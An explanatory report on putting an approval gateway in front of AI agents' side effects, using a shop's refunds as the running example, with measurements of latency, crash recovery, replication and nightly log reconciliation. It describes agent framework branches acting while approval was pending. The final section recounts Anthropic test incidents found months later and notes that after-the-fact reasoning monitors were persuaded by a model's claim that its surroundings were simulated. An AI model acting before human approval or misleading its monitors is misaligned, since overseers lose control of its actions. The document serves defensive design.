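Khan found 13 public reports from users who had run into some of these problems: six about repeated work, five about parallel pauses and two about cancellation. None describes a parallel action that ran while a person was deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's experiments. Users may also miss it, since an operator who clicks "reject" has little reason to check whether the parallel action had already run.

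### Moving the check to the effect

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. Each tool must get SoundGate's permission immediately before it changes anything. SoundGate holds an action until a person decides, keeps blocking an action after the person rejects it, releases each action only once and blocks everything from a canceled run. Connecting a tool to SoundGate takes 22 lines of Python.

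The frameworks still run their branches in parallel, but a branch that acts before approval only sends a request. In the 1,200 live runs, when SoundGate was in place, no action got through during a pause. SoundGate also released all 20 legitimate changes in a set of ordinary τ-bench tasks, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

This check would still be needed with a more dependable framework. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that long jobs can survive crashes. Temporal didn't repeat completed work, but it let a parallel action run while another branch waited for approval, which its documentation does not rule out.

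The approval check therefore belongs immediately before the payment, the last point where the shop can still stop it. Parallel branches, repeated steps and forgotten threads all have to pass that point, whichever framework started them. A pause inside the framework is still a convenient way to ask the staff member for approval, but the gateway has to enforce the answer.

Like every gateway, SoundGate cannot control a tool that nobody connected to it. Khan wrote a program that searches code for such tools, but it misses calls that the code selects only while running. A stronger defense uses the operating system to block every network connection except the one to SoundGate. An unconnected tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to act. Khan confirmed this with all five Python frameworks.

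Network rules don't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on. In another test, Khan used operating-system restrictions to close three such routes: files, connections between programs on the same machine, and shared memory. The shop would need similar restrictions if, for example, its accounting program paid every refund listed in a shared folder.

### What one checkpoint costs

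Sending every side effect through one gateway may slow a system down, as a single checkpoint did at Cursor. Lin describes an integrator that Cursor added to its system of coding agents to check the quality of the workers' output and merge it, so that they didn't all try to merge at once. With hundreds of workers, the single integrator soon became a bottleneck. Cursor tried changing the prompts and then removed the integrator.

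Checks based on fixed rules are much faster. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, CapLease took 0.92 milliseconds on average to issue, prepare and commit one authorization, and 95% of authorizations finished within 1.41 milliseconds. With eight workers, it handled 4,650 operations a second. Santos-Grueiro found that CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the authorization step.

CapLease's figure covers its whole procedure, while CommitGate's covers only the extra time compared with a simpler checking program that had the same evidence and policy. The complete path through CommitGate, including requests to two services and their database writes, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Half a millisecond is therefore too little for a shop to budget for the whole procedure, although customers won't notice a delay of 57 milliseconds.

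The integrator was slow because its work was much harder than a gateway's. It had to assess code and resolve conflicts, and each merge changed the code that the next piece of work had to fit. If a merge takes a minute, one integrator can handle 60 an hour, while Cursor's final system, which had no integrator, peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour. A gateway only compares stored values, and a refund on order 1182 usually doesn't affect the check for order 1183.

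Lin reports 10 million tool calls in one week at Cursor, or about 17 a second. If a checkpoint had handled them one at a time, at CapLease's average of 0.92 milliseconds each, it would have been busy only about 1.5% of the time. Most of those calls had no side effects and wouldn't have needed a check.

Lin also found that requiring perfect code before every commit slowed the whole system, because one small error could hold up many agents. Cursor accepted a low, steady error rate and recommends a cleanup before release, but the shop can't accept that tradeoff for refunds.

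A gateway can still become a bottleneck if it keeps a database transaction open while it waits for something slow. If it handled refunds one at a time and kept the transaction open during a half-second call to the payment service, it could pay only two refunds a second. If it kept the transaction open while a staff member decided, it might pay one an hour. The shop's gateway avoids both problems by getting approval before it starts the transaction and finishing the transaction before it contacts the payment service.

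#### Saving the record

Much of the remaining delay comes from saving the record of used approvals. Khan tested SoundGate with several ways of storing its records and different numbers of programs making requests at once.

| How SoundGate keeps its records | Programs making requests | Decisions per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory | 32 | 374,929 | 0.07 ms |
| On disk, saved one at a time | 32 | 1,295 | 19.7 ms |
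| On disk, saved in batches | 32 | 2,397 | 10.8 ms |
| On disk, saved in batches | 128 | 11,984 | 6.9 ms |
| Three copies on one machine | 32 | 1,630 | 2.1 ms |
| Three copies, with a 10 ms network round trip | 1 | 26 | 21.5 ms |

The in-memory version is the fastest, but a crash erases its record of released approvals, so it could release them again. The disk versions save each decision before reporting it. Saving in batches lets many requests share one disk write, so throughput rises with the number of programs.

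Absolute speeds depend heavily on the hardware, and the last row was measured on a single machine with a simulated network delay. Even so, 26 decisions a second is 93,600 an hour, which is more than a shop should need for refunds.

### When part of the system is down

The shop is likely to lose more time to outages than to checks. Each refund needs the gateway, its database, the program that supplies credentials and the approval service. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available 99.6% of the time. In a 30-day month, refunds would be unavailable for nearly three hours. He and Yu accept this drawback of their design, which can't send new actions while its database or credential program is down.

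Worker A's program must also fail closed, meaning that it must not pay the refund some other way if it can't reach the gateway. A direct connection "for emergencies" would let the program bypass the gateway during any outage, and an attacker could cause an outage by overloading the gateway. Khan shut SoundGate down abruptly during a session, and the next action didn't run. After restarting with its saved records, SoundGate accepted new work but refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash.

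Approvals can also expire during an outage. If the gateway is down for 20 minutes, every approval signed just before the outage will have passed its 15-minute limit, and staff will have to sign again. The gateway should not extend old approvals automatically, since the facts may have changed. When the gateway comes back, workers should retry after random delays so that they don't all send requests at once.

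Failing closed is not safe for every action, though. If a company uses an agent to block stolen payment cards, an outage that stops the agent lets thieves keep spending. The company needs to identify actions like this in advance and give staff an emergency route for them.

The gateway also has to recover its records before it accepts any requests. SoundGate first reads its whole log. If the last entry is incomplete, SoundGate skips it, because it never announced that decision. If it finds earlier damage, it does not start until a person has repaired the log. In Khan's test, reading a log with 1.7 million releases took less than four seconds, so a full check at every restart is practical.

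### Several gateways, one record

A second gateway lets the shop keep paying refunds when the first one fails, but only if both share one record of used approvals.

Copying the record from one gateway to the other is not enough if the copy arrives late:

| Event | First gateway's record | Second gateway's record |
|---|---|---|
| The staff member approves the refund | Unused | Unused |
| The first gateway marks the approval as used and pays $500 | Used | Unused |
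| The first gateway crashes before sending the update | Unavailable | Unused |
| Worker B submits the same approval to the second gateway | Unavailable | Used, and another $500 goes out |

The payment service's idempotency key may catch this duplicate, but the shop's own control has failed. To prevent the duplicate, the first gateway must not pay until enough copies have saved the change.

With three copies, any two form a majority, and at least one of them has the latest change. A new leader chosen by a majority can therefore learn which approvals have been used. If a network fault separates one copy from the other two, that copy can't reach a majority and has to refuse requests. If two copies fail, the third also has to refuse requests, even though it still works.

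Khan tested this arrangement once, on one machine, by killing the leading copy. A new leader took over within 1.9 seconds and refused to repeat an action that the old one had released. KedgeFlow's tests included no crashes, and Santos-Grueiro has not tested outages of the services that issue approvals. Evidence of how these controls behave during real outages is therefore limited compared with the evidence that they refuse bad requests.

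The shop can avoid some of this coordination by dividing up the work. In Khan's design, separate runs share no records, so different gateways can handle them. The shop could send even-numbered orders to one gateway and odd-numbered orders to another. If one gateway failed, the other could still issue refunds for its half of the orders. However, a limit that covers all orders, such as a daily refund budget of $1,000, would need either a record shared by both gateways or a fixed $500 for each. With a fixed split, one gateway might refuse a refund while the other had money left.

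### Someone has to read the log

A payment that bypasses the gateway doesn't appear in its log, and a bad payment that goes through it may look normal there, so either can go unnoticed for a long time. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth security-test incident, which had happened in January. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of test runs but missed the set that contained this incident.

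The police tip and the other cases that Anthropic disclosed in October also came to light late, and no live alert had led anyone to stop the activity. According to a White House statement quoted by Ghaffary, Anthropic discovered the cases in late September, after the activity had ended.

The records existed in the January case, but there were far too many for people to read. After finding the case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which narrowed them to 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four. Before the incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

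Automated monitors can also be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the most serious incident. The model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated persuaded the monitor that there was no real harm. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behavior.

The shop's log is much easier to check, because most of the work is comparing two lists. Every night, a program can match the payment service's refunds against the gateway's entries by idempotency key and amount. Every refund should have a matching entry. If one doesn't, somebody has found a way around the gateway or the log is incomplete, and the program should alert a named person the same night. Once a month, the owner can test the alert by paying a one-dollar refund directly from the emergency account.
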